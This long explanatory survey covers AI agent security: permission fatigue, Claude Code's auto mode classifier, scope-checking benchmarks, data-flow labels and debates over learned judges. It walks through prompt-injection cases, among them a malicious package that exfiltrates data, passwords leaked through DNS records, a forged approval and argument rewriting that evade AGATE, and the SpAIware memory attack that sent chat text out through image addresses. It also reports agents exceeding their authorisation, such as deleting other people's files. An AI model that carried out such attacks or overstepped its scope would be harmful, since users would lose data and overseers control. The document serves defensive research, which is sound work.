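Planting a dangerous command is a much better test. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but this probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

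Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This shows that they read plans more carefully than commands, but not necessarily that they are looking for danger, since they may prefer another approach.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with security. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also can't recall an email by interrupting the agent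 after it has been sent.

Developers can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, because Claude Code could run commands freely inside the boundary and ask only when it needed something outside. At that rate, a session with 50 requests would have eight. The 84% figure does not measure how carefully people read the remaining requests.

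Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is safe and within what the user authorised. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

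1. Fixed rules allow some actions immediately, including reading files and editing them inside the project folder. Auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier examines it again and reasons before it decides.
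4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. But if the user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found that ID in a list or made it up.

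Fixed rules determine which actions reach the classifier, but the classifier's answer is still a model's judgement. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox rather than a substitute for the sandbox.

### Errors over 1,000 actions

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed about 17% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of benign ones. An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

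Suppose the classifier checks 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager and 990 are benign. On average, it would miss 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 overeager actions and block 0.004 × 990 ≈ 4 benign ones. It would also correctly block 8.3 overeager actions, so about a third of its blocks would be mistakes. The proportion depends heavily on the mix:

| Overeager actions per 1,000 | Overeager actions missed | Benign actions blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
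|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 32% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.8 | 8% |

A mistaken block usually leads to one retry, whereas a miss could delete a database. The 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions. About nine of those were missed, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

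In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, if a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

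Newer figures are better, though they measure other things. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands that the paid testers saw, while the testers caught about 14%. These commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to judge than overeager ones. In a separate test with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

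Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But its latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% without auto mode, so this result is mainly evidence about the models rather than auto mode.

Willison (2026), in a comment on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of the security results. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download program then sends out all the data it can reach. The command looks like ordinary set-up, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

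### Limits that the user never stated

Error rates were much higher in independent tests on vague requests. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They used 128 tasks from a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Each request in the benchmark has deliberately unclear limits.

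The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files connected with certain tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again:

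| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error became less common, which adjusting the classifier's caution could not have achieved. Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing sentence. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to give a verdict whenever the second stage consulted it. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so mistaken blocks on another set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

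Ordinary software could prevent some of the remaining errors. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. A fixed rule that blocked every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 16.

Job cancellations were harder to check because a command may contain only a job number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. In tests of several models with the limits stated, the checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them. However, Anthropic withholds tool results because they can contain injected instructions. Software could instead look up the job's owner and pass on only that name. A fixed rule could then compare the owner with the user, so that check would not need a classifier.

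Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. But Yang and colleagues took the missing limits from the answer key, so the study doesn't show whether users would remember to state them.

### Questions that need a person

Someone who forgot to mention ownership could at least have checked whose files they were, but other requests depend on something only the user knows. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise all the "urgent" emails in an inbox. The user might mean emails with a deadline in the next 24 hours, or those with a particular label. Even a perfect model couldn't know which without asking or having learned the user's habits.

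A permission rule wouldn't prompt the question either. The agent is allowed to read the whole inbox under either definition, so no tool call breaks the policy, and the user gets the wrong summary. The agent has to recognise the ambiguity itself. Claude Code does this to some extent. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

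In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report and propose a fix. The report includes a command that downloads and runs a program to reproduce the bug. Running the command is relevant to the task but could give an attacker control. Whether that risk is acceptable is up to the developer or the company, and the company could decide in advance by banning unapproved code from the internet.

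Xiang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask such questions at the start, to avoid interrupting the user later, and learn from the answers. They compare the agent to a new human assistant, who asks many questions at first. If the agent remembers what "urgent" means to this user, one answer can be enough for months. That is a much better use of the user's attention than repeatedly approving the same harmless command.

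### Users who cannot read commands

A person can make a useful decision only if they understand the request. Anthropic gives this command as an example:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

The command deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in the current folder and all its subfolders. Most developers could work this out, but many users of Claude Cowork could not. If Cowork asked them to approve the command, they could only guess or trust the agent's explanation, and an agent that had misunderstood the task would probably explain the command wrongly too.

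For these users, Anthropic recommends an always-on boundary that administrators set. Cowork's virtual machine limits the command to the folders the user has shared, whether or not anyone understands the command. If a folder is shared in the mode that forbids deletion, the command fails. The user still has to choose which folders to share, but they can reasonably make that choice because it concerns their own files.

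A boundary is weaker if it allows exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's limits. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injection or a tired user clicking to approve could let a command run without those limits.

### Fewer approvals under data-flow rules

Data-flow labels can also reduce the number of questions, and Kolluri and colleagues devised two measures of this benefit. For a run τ, let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls that fail the label check and therefore need approval. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, adds up *v*(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes. The second is the share of all *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

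TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*) / *n*

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it finishes if someone is always available to approve.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the unprotected agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. With at most one approval per task, Prudentia completed 79.5% of tasks, compared with 63.2% for the unprotected agent and 72.7% for FIDES.

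Prudentia achieves this partly by taking the policy into account when it plans. Its instructions require it to give a reason before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, and to list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. If any of those calls would then need approval, it can ask the user to endorse the text. Otherwise, it opens the variable without asking. In one task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Both required reading untrusted text, but the agent only had to show the results to the user, so it finished without any approvals.

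The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals in total and FIDES needed 7.8, but FIDES completed fewer tasks. The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can have a lower load because it fails more often.

Endorsement also makes each answer more consequential. If a user endorses an email that lists jobs, and an attacker has hidden an extra instruction near the end, the endorsement covers that instruction too.

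Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approves legitimate requests and stops every attack, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the planted commands. Asking less often may help, since the testers did better early in a session, but even early on they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Label checks also can't replace approvals that guard against ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads a trusted message and books the wrong day, every label will be correct, so the check won't trigger a request for approval.

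## Choosing among permitted actions

An agent that books the wrong day breaks no rule, because it is allowed to use the calendar on either day. Permissions leave that choice to the model, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this is unavoidable. Their Proposition 1 showed that a model's reading of its input can't guarantee security. Proposition 2, the matching result for usefulness, states that knowing who wrote each input and what the access rules allow isn't enough to select the right action among several permitted ones.

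The proof compares two tasks with the same people, permissions and tools. The access rules permit actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in both tasks, but only *a*₁ completes one task and only *a*₂ completes the other. Suppose Ava's support agent may either refund an order or send a replacement. On Monday she wants a refund for one customer, and on Tuesday she wants a replacement for another. Her permissions are the same on both days, so a rule that chooses using only permissions must give the same answer on both. It can refuse both actions, or it can pick one that will be wrong on one of the days.

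Something else therefore has to supply the goal. It could be a button marked "Refund", but if Ava types her request in ordinary English, in practice a language model has to interpret it. The proof also covers tasks that differ only in whether the request is genuine. For example, the Anthropic employee who pasted in an attacker's prompt had the same permissions as on any other day.

### Combining limits with judgement

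The two propositions imply that a usable system needs both rules to limit the agent's actions and judgement to select an action. If *P* is the set of actions the rules permit and *s* is the action the model selects, the system runs *s* only if *s* ∈ *P*.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt illustrate this with two extreme systems. One refuses everything, so nobody can misuse it, but it never completes a task either. The other carries out every action that the access rules permit, so it does what the user needs, but also anything an attacker wants that the rules allow.

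In a combined system, rules define the set of permitted actions, *P*, and a model chooses from it. If the model chooses badly, the worst outcome is the most harmful action in *P*. If the rules leave out an action that the task needs, the model can't complete the task, however well it chooses. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't know whether every system that mixes rules and models can be split into these two parts without losing security or usefulness.

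### A setup command in a bug report

An agent permitted to run commands would break no rule by running the setup command in Xiang and colleagues' earlier bug-report example. But the command downloads a script, and if that script is malicious, it could send out secrets from the developer's environment or alter the project.

An honest user could file a report with the same kind of command, and a ban on unapproved code would block both uses. Banning all instructions from outside sources would block far more legitimate work. Li and colleagues point out that most such instructions are harmless, like a login prompt on a checkout page. In their AgentDyn tests with GPT-4o, two filters for detecting injected instructions cut task completion from 53.3% to 0% with one and 10% with the other, because they failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

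An attacker can also influence which action the agent chooses, without changing the list of actions, by falsifying the facts it relies on. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, the agent should book a day's hike if it won't rain tomorrow, and otherwise buy two cinema tickets. Anyone who can falsify the forecast can choose which of the two the agent does. As with the inflated payment for Joe's flowers, every tool call is one that the user might have wanted.

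Checking where each value came from doesn't fully solve this problem. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) describes PACT, a system that lets a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient. PACT's guarantee doesn't cover attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only trusted values, or attacks that put harmful text in a permitted field.

### Permitted steps that are harmful together

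In some attacks, no single step looks wrong. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it in a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Agents routinely read files and update DNS records. But the value is the server's password for an online service, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

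*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) traces this problem to policies that check each tool separately. An agent allowed to read a file and update a record can combine the two actions to publish the file, even though nobody meant to allow that.

A rule can take earlier steps into account. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of allowing network access for a weather query but blocking it after the agent has read sensitive local data. The paper compared a logic-based rule engine, a hand-written program and a language model, giving each the same structured facts about tools and tasks. With the full policy, all three classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Performance fell substantially without the rules about combinations of steps and about whether a tool's effects matched its description. The model did as well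 as the rules, but the test was small. A judge with a true error rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

Rules about sequences can also block a lot of ordinary work, since agents often read something private and then contact a server. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study by Katsaros in which general rules of this kind fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

### How AGATE connects the steps

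AGATE checks tool calls in the harness without using a model to make the decision. It keeps records from one call to the next and applies several checks:

- **Authority:** the organisation must have allowed the tool, or someone must have approved this exact call. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses. A document claiming that the user has already approved something has no effect.
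- **Source of the data:** AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages that the agent reads. If one of them turns up in a call that would send data across a protected boundary, the organisation's policy determines whether it may go there.
- **Known attack patterns:** six fixed patterns block actions such as wiping logs.
- **Repetition:** a repeated request with an outside effect needs new approval, even if its wording has changed.

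Zhang and colleagues concluded from the design that, for the DNS update, the source check could match the password with the file it came from. They ran their tests without AGATE, and agents on both harnesses tested put a dummy value into the DNS update.

Other runs without AGATE suggest why such checks might be needed. When the text made the attack fairly obvious, agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. When routine wording hid the attack in ordinary work, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. The two sets used different scenarios and scoring methods, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

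Zhang and colleagues then tried AGATE on 12 scenarios involving business tools, such as refunds and deleting email. They varied how many tools the organisation had allowed in advance:

| Tools allowed in advance | Calls blocked for lack of authority | Calls blocked by data or path rules |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| A minimal list for each scenario | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

With fewer tools allowed, the authority check blocked more calls and the data rules blocked fewer. These totals count blocked calls rather than prevented attacks, and an agent that keeps retrying can add several. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agent could complete with no tools allowed in advance.

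In an earlier comparison, agents made the call the attacker wanted in all 12 scenarios on a harness where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on a harness where it could block them. One of those two calls was a legitimate message. However, agents on the second harness never received the instruction that carried the scenario's content into their context, so blocking may explain little of the difference.

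The other call exposed a weakness in AGATE's text matching. AGATE blocked an agent that relied on a forged approval and tried to permanently delete email. The agent then rewrote the arguments, so the text no longer matched and the deletion call went through to the simulated mailbox. Translating or paraphrasing the text could also defeat the match.

The source check also blocked calls in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight blocked calls only reused text legitimately, which is much of what file processing involves. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often a block made the whole task fail.

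Ideally, AGATE would give the same verdict no matter how an attacker split a harmful effect into steps. Zhang and colleagues call this property decomposition invariance and say they haven't shown that AGATE has it. Testing for it would require keeping the effect and the policy fixed while varying the number of steps and where they occur.

### A judge that sees only a summary of the change

Xiang and colleagues conclude that fixed rules won't be enough for general-purpose agents, and that a learned model has to make some security decisions. In the earlier example of the retired billing address, suppose the agent proposes to replace "/v1/invoices" with "/v2/invoices/search". A program can check that the new address is well formed, but it can't easily check whether the address serves the user's task or adds a risky source of data. Xiang and colleagues compare this to image recognition, where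 it is easy to write a rule that finds edges between pixels but very hard to write one that recognises a cat.

Under this design, the model acting as judge would see a structured record of the task and the proposed change, but not the web page or email that prompted the change. It would answer only a narrow question, such as whether the change fits the task. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to approve everything, that instruction would never reach the judge as ordinary text. Developers could also train the judge for this one job, which should be easier than making a model resist any text in any task.

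This protects the judge from hidden instructions, but not from false information. The new web address still comes from outside, so a planted page could supply a convincing one that belongs to the attacker. The judge would then see it without the surrounding text that might have made the address look suspicious. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar difficulty with job cancellations. A fixed rule that the new address must belong to the same company would help, but only for changes that someone had anticipated.

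Xiang and colleagues accept that a system with such a judge can't have a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones require a lot of effort, much as a sensible human assistant may fall for a good phishing email but not for a stranger's absurd demand on social media. That standard is reasonable for sorting email but much less reassuring for an agent that can empty a bank account.

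### Listing instructions before following them

The first of Xiang and colleagues' two proposals separates recognising an instruction from deciding to follow it. The model lists every instruction it would follow, and software traces each one to its source by comparing it with the input. The system then decides how to handle those from outside sources.

In the strictest mode, it blocks them all, including the setup command in the bug report. Another mode asks the developer to approve the command. A third is designed to interrupt people less often. Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether it should contain instructions, and the system rejects any that appear where none were expected. The bug report would probably pass this test, since bug reports are supposed to explain how to reproduce the bug. A confined judge would then receive a proposed step such as "run the downloaded script",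 its source and the steps so far, but not the report itself.

Listing instructions also helps the system identify sources that contain attacks and discard them entirely. Otherwise, a model that ignores a malicious instruction in a document may still rely on the rest of that document.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, tested an early version called IntentGuard on two open models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. They wrote the opening of the model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, then had it revise the list before answering. If an instruction matched untrusted text, the software hid that text and ran the model again.

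On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, IntentGuard cut the success rate of attacks that adapted to the defence from 100% to 8.5% for Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% for gpt-oss-20B. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks, and the task completion rate fell in only one of the four settings, from 84% to 81%.

The method depends on the list being complete. In an AgentDojo test with Qwen3-32B under attack, Kang and colleagues compared the lists with what the model did:

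| | Not on the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

The model carried out 30.2% of the instructions, and more than a third of those (10.9 out of 30.2) weren't on its list. These figures combine the user's instructions with the attacker's, so they don't give the share of attacks that went unlisted. But a rule about sources can't block an instruction that the model follows without listing it. Xiang and colleagues suggest training models to list their instructions faithfully, which they expect to be easier than training them to ignore every malicious one.

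### Checks that a model writes and code runs

They also propose having a model write a small program that checks outside data at a particular step. Suppose the user wants Acme's fourth-quarter revenue from its investor page. The model might write a check that takes the figure only from the revenue cell of a table with "Quarter" and "Q4" in its header, accepts only digits, commas and full stops, and records where on the page the figure was. Ordinary code then applies the check and ignores every paragraph on the page, including any planted instructions.

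Once written, the check always treats the same page the same way, but it may be the wrong check. If the model writes it before reading the page, the check may not match how Acme labels its tables. If the model reads the page first, an attacker can influence the check. Either way, the check would accept a false number in the right cell.

Such checks are easier to review when they come from a standing policy rather than a single request. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before use. At run time, the checks use only what the user has written and what tools have returned, never the model's claims. They run in microseconds without calling a model.

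### Whether a learned judge can be trusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a model to decide what an agent may do, because this makes the trusted computing base unpredictable. A cryptographic check can also fail by chance, but its designers can limit the probability of failure. One guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, whatever else the attacker does. A model's error rate depends on the input, which an attacker can partly choose. There is also no exact specification of what the model should allow in every situation, so nobody can prove that its decisions are correct.

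The two papers agree that models should interpret requests and make plans, and that ordinary software should enforce whatever rules people can state precisely. They disagree about whether a model's approval should ever be enough to let a protected action run.

How much a system's security relies on a judge depends partly on what the system is meant to guarantee. Suppose fixed rules define a set of permitted actions, *P*, and the judge can only reject actions within it. The agent then can't act outside *P*, even if the judge is completely fooled. But *P* includes harmful setup scripts as well as harmless ones, so a guarantee that the agent will run only harmless ones depends on the judge. If the judge can also add actions to *P*, the guarantee that the agent stays within the original set depends on the judge too, unless another fixed limit applies.

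Learned components can also enter the trusted base less visibly. PACT's final check only compares labels, but a model helps decide where some values came from. On 20 real tools, the automatic process identified 77.4% of sources correctly. When unsure, it chooses the less trusted label, so many of its errors probably block legitimate work rather than allow attacks. With the three strongest models tested, PACT stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 38.1–46.4% of tasks. With perfect labels, it stopped every attack and completed every task on smaller, purpose-built tests.

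### An experiment to settle the dispute

AgentDyn provides the closest existing evidence. On three commercial models, agents using DRIFT, which relies on a model to judge departures from its plan, completed 27–34% of tasks under attack, and attacks succeeded 0.8–3.1% of the time. Without a defence, agents completed 55–57%, and attacks succeeded 11.9–37.8% of the time. With CaMeL, whose plans are fixed, agents completed none. A learned judge may therefore have made some of these tasks possible. But DRIFT and CaMeL differ in many other ways, and AgentDyn did not adapt its attacks to either defence.

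A better experiment would use one agent, one set of tasks that need new permissions partway through, and the same outer limits throughout. Only the method of granting those permissions would change:

- Fixed rules refuse every new permission.
- A confined judge approves or refuses each one from a structured record.
- A model writes a check before the agent reads any outside data, and code makes the decision.

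An attacker who knew the design would train separately against each version, using more and more attempts. Researchers would count both forbidden tool calls and harm done through permitted actions, such as a changed payment amount. Xiang and colleagues' position would gain support if the judge allowed many more completed tasks than the other two methods and successful attacks remained rare as attempts increased. If the attacker kept finding inputs that fooled the judge, the objection in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* would look much stronger. If the written checks allowed as many completed tasks as the judge, there would be little reason to have a model make the decision.

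Even a good test result for the judge would be a measured rate rather than a guarantee. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. A claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeed would therefore require about 3,000 attacks with no successes, and it would hold only for attacks like those tested.

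## Answers, summaries and code that must be judged by content

An agent can choose the right tool at every step, obey every rule and still give the user a false answer. Permissions govern what an agent does and where its data goes, but whether a text is true, complete or harmful usually depends on facts that are not in the tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore limits its argument to actions and data flows, and does not cover how to stop a model from stating falsehoods, flattering its users or deceiving them.

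### What software can check in an output

Suppose an agent writes a weekly report on a software project and sends it to the manager, Priya. Ordinary software can check some properties of the report before it goes out:

| Property | Possible check | Error that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Only Priya receives the report | The report is false |
| Format and type | Every bug has the rating "low", "high" or "critical" | A critical bug has the rating "low" |
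| Exact values | The number of open bugs matches the bug tracker | Someone closed a bug without fixing it |
| Meaning | No fixed check covers every case | – |

Software can check an exact value only if a reliable record contains it. No record lists everything Priya needs to know, so software can't check the report this way.

Developers can sometimes replace a question about meaning with one about exact values. For example, software can check that a report lists every bug rated "critical" in the tracker, instead of judging whether the report covers everything important. That check is useful, but it relies on someone having rated the bugs correctly.

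### Summaries that obey every data-flow rule

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit in FIDES. Suppose a quarantined model summarises three emails for a colleague on Slack. If one email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty, the model may follow it, and the colleague then gets a blank message even though every label is correct and the policy allowed every call.

Software could easily reject a blank message. It would have much more trouble with a fluent summary that leaves out one customer's complaint.

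One AgentDojo attack tries to make a travel assistant recommend a particular place enthusiastically. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful injection, because it neither changes the agent's tool calls nor reveals anything confidential. The recommendation keeps its untrusted label, so an application could display a warning beside it or refuse to show it. But by default, their system, FIDES, treats replies to the user as inconsequential and checks labels only before tool calls. A rule that blocked all untrusted text in replies would stop the planted recommendation, but it would also block every accurate summary of a hotel review.

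*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model for a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV that slants the summary, and gets extra attention as a result. The employer chose the right document and is entitled to read the summary, so a rule about data flows would not block it.

Security teams use models to summarise logs of activity on their computers. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), with simple defences in place, one kind of planted text made models omit an attack, play it down or advise that no action was needed in 96% of summaries. The rate was still 38% when the system restricted the form of the output. A monitor that checked only for an explicit all-clear would have missed nearly all of these summaries.

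Checking a summary against its source may not be enough either. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), planted text made most of the tested models accept every paper, or reject every paper if the text was hostile, but it hardly changed the part of the review that summarised the paper. An editor who checked only the summary would find nothing wrong and might trust the verdict more.

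Companies have begun to use similar methods for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that contain hidden instructions. Clicking one sends the assistant these instructions, which are meant to be stored in its memory and influence what it recommends later.

An attacker may not need to include an instruction. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search snippets so that a simplified AI search overview would favor them over competing results. It also showed that manipulated snippets could lead to inaccurate or harmful summaries. A filter that looks for hidden commands would probably miss a snippet that is merely persuasive.

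An error in a summary can spread if another agent relies on that summary. Anthropic warns that a system gives attackers a new way in if it trusts a sub-agent's report more than the raw material behind it. Keeping the raw material's untrusted label on the report avoids that mistake, but the report may still be wrong.

### A harmful answer to an authorised user

The answer to a user's question goes to its intended recipient, so a rule on recipients allows the answer however dangerous it is. Secrecy labels don't help if the information is public or comes from the model's training.

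Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic restrictions, which concern the form of a text, from semantic restrictions, which concern its meaning. A ban on a list of words is syntactic, and ordinary software can enforce it. A ban on instructions for committing crimes is semantic, and a word list would enforce it poorly because it might block a doctor's question about poisons and miss a poisoner's question that uses different words.

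The strictest syntactic rule allows only answers from an approved list. The developer can read every possible answer in advance, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model then works like a large lookup table. That might be acceptable for answering questions about a bank's opening hours, but not for a general assistant.

Some harmful answers are hard even for an expert to recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Each sentence could pass as ordinary commercial advice. The discrimination might become clear only after the company has followed the plan for a year.

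### Code that runs outside the sandbox

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that lets customers download their invoices:

```
def download_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    require_login(user)
    return database.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

Suppose an agent writes a function that lets customers download invoices. The code has valid syntax, uses only approved functions, returns the right type of data and passes a test in which a customer downloads her own invoice. But it never checks who owns the invoice, so any customer can read other people's by trying different invoice numbers. The flaw exposes only invented test data in the agent's sandbox, and starts exposing customers' invoices when the company deploys the function with its real database.

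A flaw in generated code could be an honest mistake or the result of an attack. *ImportSnare* (2025) examines how attackers can hijack the manuals that models consult when they write code. It notes that simply filtering out instructions would significantly reduce functionality. Programmers need the instructions that manuals contain.

No program can detect every flaw of this kind. Glukhov and colleagues base this point on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what algorithms can determine. Write ⟨*M*⟩ for the text of a program *M*, *L*(*M*) for the set of inputs it accepts, and 𝒫 for the set of permitted behaviours. If some programs behave in a permitted way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether

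*L*(*M*) ∈ 𝒫.

The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect viruses and other malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

A checker can still guarantee a property if it rejects every program it can't verify. The type checker in the earlier bibliography example guarantees only that every entry comes from the approved database. A company could similarly reject any code that reads an invoice without supplying the customer's identity. This would also reject some sound programs, and it would catch the flaw above only because someone had thought to specify that property.

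### When displaying an answer sends data

Showing a reply on a screen can leak data because the app may have to contact other computers to do it. If the reply includes an image, the app requests the image from a web address. That address can contain other text, which the server receiving the request can record.

The attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory used this route. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, an account by the security researcher who found the flaw in 2024, describes the steps:

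1. The user asked ChatGPT to analyse an untrusted document or visited a malicious website through it.
2. Hidden text there made the model save an instruction to its long-term memory.
3. In later conversations, the model followed that instruction and added an invisible image to its replies, with the user's messages in the image's address.
4. The macOS app tried to load the image, which delivered the messages to the attacker's server.

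The model never called a tool for sending messages. A policy that covered such tools but treated replies as harmless would have missed the leak.

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the app rather than on OpenAI's servers, and the new macOS and Android apps came out without it. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the same reply was checked in one app but not in another.

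In September 2024, OpenAI blocked the image route in the macOS app, but websites and documents could still plant false memories, which could mislead the user in later conversations. The researcher had first reported planted memories that May, and OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that collects public web addresses much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations. Let *I* be the set of addresses it has found. An agent may load an address *u* automatically only if

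*u* ∈ *I*.

If an address isn't in *I*, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. If a hijacked model adds someone's password to an address, the resulting address almost certainly won't be in *I*, because the crawler has never seen the password. The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise the password or the attack.

A list of trusted websites would be weaker, because a trusted site can redirect a request to an attacker's server. OpenAI also found that strict lists produce frequent warnings, which may train people to click through them. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes an earlier test in which the researcher found two approved domains whose server logs he could read.

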